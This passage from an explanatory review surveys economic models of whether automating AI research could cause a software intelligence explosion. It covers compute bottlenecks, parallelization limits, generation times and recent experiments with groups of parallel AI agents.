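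They then repeated the analysis, replacing total computing power with the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. As training runs grew, each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, but companies did not replace them with staff. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

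So the same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as the scarce input. The data are better for the version that uses total computing power. For the version that uses the number of possible frontier experiments, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of possible experiments constant, and they warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

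Tom Davidson had already argued against a strict ceiling in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Studies of American manufacturing put σ at about 0.7. If labour and computing power matter equally today, even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could then make software progress only about six times as fast. Davidson finds this implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones. Davidson guesses that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. At the lower end, progress could become about 30 times as fast, and the ceiling would matter little until labour had grown by a factor of around 100,000.

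Davidson also points out that more efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. This does not help if the experiments have to be near the frontier, because companies use the same algorithms to train larger systems. But over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so companies could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. However, the number of researchers rose over the same period, so the argument shows only that labour could compensate for the shortage at that scale.

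The disagreement is largely about whether AI researchers can keep learning more from smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs with less than a thousandth of its computing power, as Eth and Davidson note. If AI researchers matched this but did no better, they could run a larger number of useful experiments than you would expect from the raw numbers, but the ceiling would remain. To keep raising it, they would have to make reliable predictions from ever smaller runs.

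### When people still do part of the research

All the models so far begin when AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop could already sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They measure AI capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. By their calculation, the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain an acceleration, although they think it is getting stronger.

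Tadepalli also assumes that people keep some of the work, and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency.

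Tadepalli calculates the return for efficiency by dividing its growth rate, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year, which gives 1.07. The calculation for capability starts with the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. After adjusting for how poorly research tasks substitute for one another, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45 for capability. Efficiency has the lower return, so it is more likely to be the obstacle.

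Both central estimates are above 1, but both are uncertain. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, and 49% of the draws produced an explosion. A central estimate of 1.07 is so close to the threshold that wide ranges would put roughly half of the draws on each side of it. The 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published estimates, and the historical data behind them are too noisy to support a precise probability. The model also leaves out experiment compute, which could prevent an explosion, and AI with better research judgment than any human, which could cause one. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, where published estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth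 with the fastest.

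## Testing whether very many AI researchers can work at once

If λ is constant, as the models of automated research assume, enough researchers can make any amount of progress in any length of time, however short. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, uses a robot factory to explain why this is implausible. Suppose the factory's engineers normally need a year to double its productivity. With λ = 0.75, about two million times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes. But engineers have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, usually several times over. With today's tools, no number of people could do that in ten minutes.

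Historical data provide little evidence about such large numbers of researchers. In the American data, research input grew about 30-fold over 66 years, whereas the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues expect would be thousands of times the staff of today's frontier companies. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that λ and β are constant, so in their model an acceleration can begin and later end. A forecaster who takes this approach still has to decide how λ changes as the number of researchers grows.

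### A ceiling that technology can raise

Trammell proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, raw research input or parallelization technology. The latter covers everything researchers need to divide their work, do it at the same time and put the results together. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If P is the largest research input that the current parallelization technology can put to use, the idea production function becomes

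dA/dt = δ · min(R, P)^λ · A^φ

As long as R is below P, this is the usual equation. Once R reaches P, extra researchers add nothing until P rises. Trammell thinks P has usually grown fast enough that the number of researchers limited research more than P did. If so, the published estimates of λ and r describe research with R below P and contain no information about how high P is.

He distinguishes three cases, which are easiest to follow with numbers. Take Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 for r. Each doubling of technology then doubles the number of AI researchers, while 1.78 times as many (2 to the power 1/1.2) would be enough to keep the growth rate constant. Once R has reached the ceiling, the outcome depends on how much P rises with each doubling of technology:

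- If P at least doubles, the ceiling never holds research back, and the usual explosion follows.
- If P rises by a factor between 1.78 and 2, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If P rises by a factor of 1.78, growth stays constant. Automation may have made it much faster than before, but it does not keep accelerating.

If P rises by less than that, growth slows. The requirement is much easier to meet when r is high. When r is 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, P has to rise by only 21% per doubling for growth to stay constant. A forecaster who believes r is barely above 1 therefore has the most reason to worry about parallelization.

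In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Even so, he expects that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion. He argues that the usual evidence for one is incomplete, especially about its timing, because hardly anyone has studied how fast P grows.

### Why research is hard to divide

Some research steps have to wait for earlier ones. A training run, for example, changes a neural network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) a little at a time, and each change starts from the result of the one before. More chips let a company do more training runs at once, but shortening any one run takes a technical advance, such as faster chips. A company with unlimited chips would still have to wait, so this limit is separate from a shortage of experiment compute.

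Trying every possible model at once is infeasible. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Trammell calculates that just storing them with today's technology would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

The other difficulty is dividing the work so that people or AI systems do not repeat it. Shared records show agents what their colleagues have finished, but not what those colleagues will do next. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four AI agents that shared notes while rewriting a program in assembly language, a processor's low-level code. Two of them independently chose the same next step before either could see what the other was trying. One then posted a note claiming that line of work, but they overlapped again, because a note only helps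 if the other agent reads it in time.

In some ways, AI copies should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental results without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large but limited one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives another reason to expect a higher λ for AI. It cites work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect among humans to a fall in average ability. The most able people become researchers first, so average ability falls as the workforce grows. This would not happen with copies of an AI system, which are all equally able. Removing half of the shortfall from 1 would raise a λ of 0.75 to nearly 0.9.

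But copies of an AI tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks this lack of variety is a severe limitation today, but expects that developers will eventually be able to train teams of AIs whose thinking varies more than people's does.

He also lists two advantages that do not depend on the number of researchers. AI systems may develop better research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, much faster than people can. They will presumably not leave to found competing companies, and in some growth models staying helps technology enormously. Both advantages could speed up progress even if P stayed the same.

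### Limits without a hard ceiling

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace the power function with a logarithm, an idea they credit to Trammell:

g = θ · ln(S)

Here S is research effort and θ is a constant. The reasoning is that researchers first divide up the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel, so additional researchers have less and less to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse choose the units of S so that a small increase in S from today's level has the same effect as with λ = 0.75. Every tenfold increase in researchers then adds the same amount to the growth rate, about 1.7 times today's rate.

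The table compares this formula with a constant λ and with a hard ceiling. The ceiling of 100 times today's number of researchers is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real ceiling.

| Increase in researchers | Speed with constant λ = 0.75 | Speed with the logarithm | Speed with λ = 0.75 and a ceiling at 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.6 times today's | 2.7 times | 5.6 times |
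| 1,000-fold | 178 times | 6.2 times | 32 times |
| 10-million-fold | 178,000 times | 13 times | 32 times |

The last row is MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario for the decade after AI research effort matches that of humans. With a constant λ and β = 2.4, they calculate that the decade would bring more than 300 years of progress at the current rate. The logarithm gives only a 13-fold speed-up, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that with this formula their case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear, although they still think that much progress is likely. Doubling the factory's productivity in ten minutes would still be possible in principle, but the number of engineers required would have more than 30,000 digits.

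In discussing his work on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson considered a formula in which weekly progress is log(1000 + √(L × E)), where L is research labour and E is the supply of experiments. While the square root is well below 1,000, increasing it adds a roughly proportional amount of progress, but the gains then fall off steeply. Raising the square root from 1,000 to a million makes progress only 1.8 times as fast.

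Davidson does not believe this formula. Applied to other sciences, it would mean that expanding research stopped being useful past some point, and he knows of no field where that has happened. He also thinks it underestimates how much better and faster experiments could become. Finally, he objects that the constant has to be chosen so that past growth in research helped a great deal but further growth hardly helps. This last objection is good, but the first is weaker. Human research grew slowly enough for its tools and institutions to keep up, so we haven't seen what happens when the number of researchers grows much faster than those do.

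### Feedback that arrives in rounds

When AI does all the research, S in the logarithmic formula is proportional to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = θ · A · ln(kA). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) analyses equations of this form. Growth keeps accelerating, but A never becomes infinite in a finite time, whereas it would with a constant λ and an r above 1. If ideas get even slightly harder to find, so that the growth rate is divided by A^β with β above zero, the growth rate eventually falls.

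Ord's main argument applies even without a logarithm. In the usual equations, each improvement immediately helps to find the next. But a company has to develop an improvement, build it into a new AI system and put that system to work before the next round can benefit. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. For A to become infinite by some date, infinitely many rounds must happen before then, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero.

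The rounds also have to shrink quickly enough. If the first round takes a year and each one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If the second round instead takes half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit. If no round can be shorter than a day, A can never reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain in each round.

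The minimum generation time matters more for a forecast than whether A could become infinite, because it can turn accelerating growth into steady growth. If each round improves AI by the same percentage, growth accelerates while automation shortens the rounds, then becomes exponential at a fast but constant rate once the rounds stop getting shorter. Later, growth levels off as AI approaches its limits.

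By the end of the 17-month projection from Chan and colleagues, software doubles about every two weeks. If a round still took three months, each one would have to improve software about 100-fold. Developers might avoid this by continuing to shorten training, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and some improvements, such as changes to the software around an AI model, take only seconds to try. Ord expects such quick improvements would soon run out if the model itself did not change. He recommends that governments consider requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, because nobody can tell from a rising growth rate alone whether the rounds will keep getting shorter.

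### Experiments with parallel agents

Trammell proposes measuring the limit directly. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and compare their progress after a fixed time. Because every group starts from the same place, the comparison would help separate the effect of working in parallel from that of ideas getting harder to find. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the limit rises as those tools improve.

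His full paper also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If two changes each cut training time by 20% on their own and by 36% together, different teams could have found them at the same time. If one works only after the other is in place, they probably had to be found in order. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers to study the role of computing power.

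The widest range of group sizes so far comes from software engineering. In *Agensh* (2026), groups of agents running the same model had six hours to reproduce existing programs. Averaged over five programs, one agent passed 19.3% of the tests, eight passed 20.7%, 32 passed 26.5% and 128 passed 28.8%. On one of the programs, pandoc, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. If the average score is taken as the amount of progress, the increase from one agent to 128 implies a λ of only about 0.08. That estimate is probably too low, because the score cannot exceed 100% and the remaining tests are likely to be harder. But reproducing an existing program may be easier to divide up than looking for a new idea.

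The groups tested on research problems have been much smaller. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compares four parallel agents with one on four optimisation tasks. The larger group did better on three of them, by 21% in one case. The extra agents brought no gain on the fourth, training a small language model, which is the task most like Trammell's proposal. In *AI-Supervisor* (2026), between one and seven agents looked for gaps in existing research. The best result was no better with seven agents than with one, and the average was highest with three. But those agents had to agree on their findings instead of dividing up the work, so the experiment is weak evidence about λ.

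Many experiments add equipment along with agents. *ENPIRE* (2026) reports that larger groups of agents found a successful way to train robots much sooner, but each agent had its own robot. In *AIRA2* (2026), by Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, each agent had its own graphics chip, and eight chips allowed about eight times as many experiments. These results don't show what happens when agents are added but the hardware stays fixed. When computing power is fixed, *AutoScientists* (2026) recommends using only as many experimenting agents as that computing power can keep busy.

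With fixed hardware, better organisation can help more than extra agents. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once to search for faster code. Early on, agents had reserved every graphics chip and more agents were waiting, yet the chips were busy only about 13% of the time, because each reservation included preparatory work that did not need the chip. *CompoundingKernel* moved this work elsewhere and made several other changes, after which it tested 3.6 times as many candidates an hour on the same chips. Some of that gain may have come from other progress in the meantime, and the project has not yet varied the number of agents to find the limit. The reorganisation is still a good example of an improvement in parallelization technology.

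Letting agents communicate does not always improve their results. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares three ways of organising agents that write code for graphics chips. When agents shared results and had specialised roles, their code took 1.9 to 27.5% less time to run than code from agents working independently, and 1.3 to 33.9% less than code from agents that shared results but had no special roles. Since the largest reduction is in the second comparison, sharing alone must have been worse than working independently in at least one case. One danger of sharing is that every agent follows the same early lead. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent with tools for running several experiments at once spent its time fixing coordination problems and did worse than when it ran them one after another.
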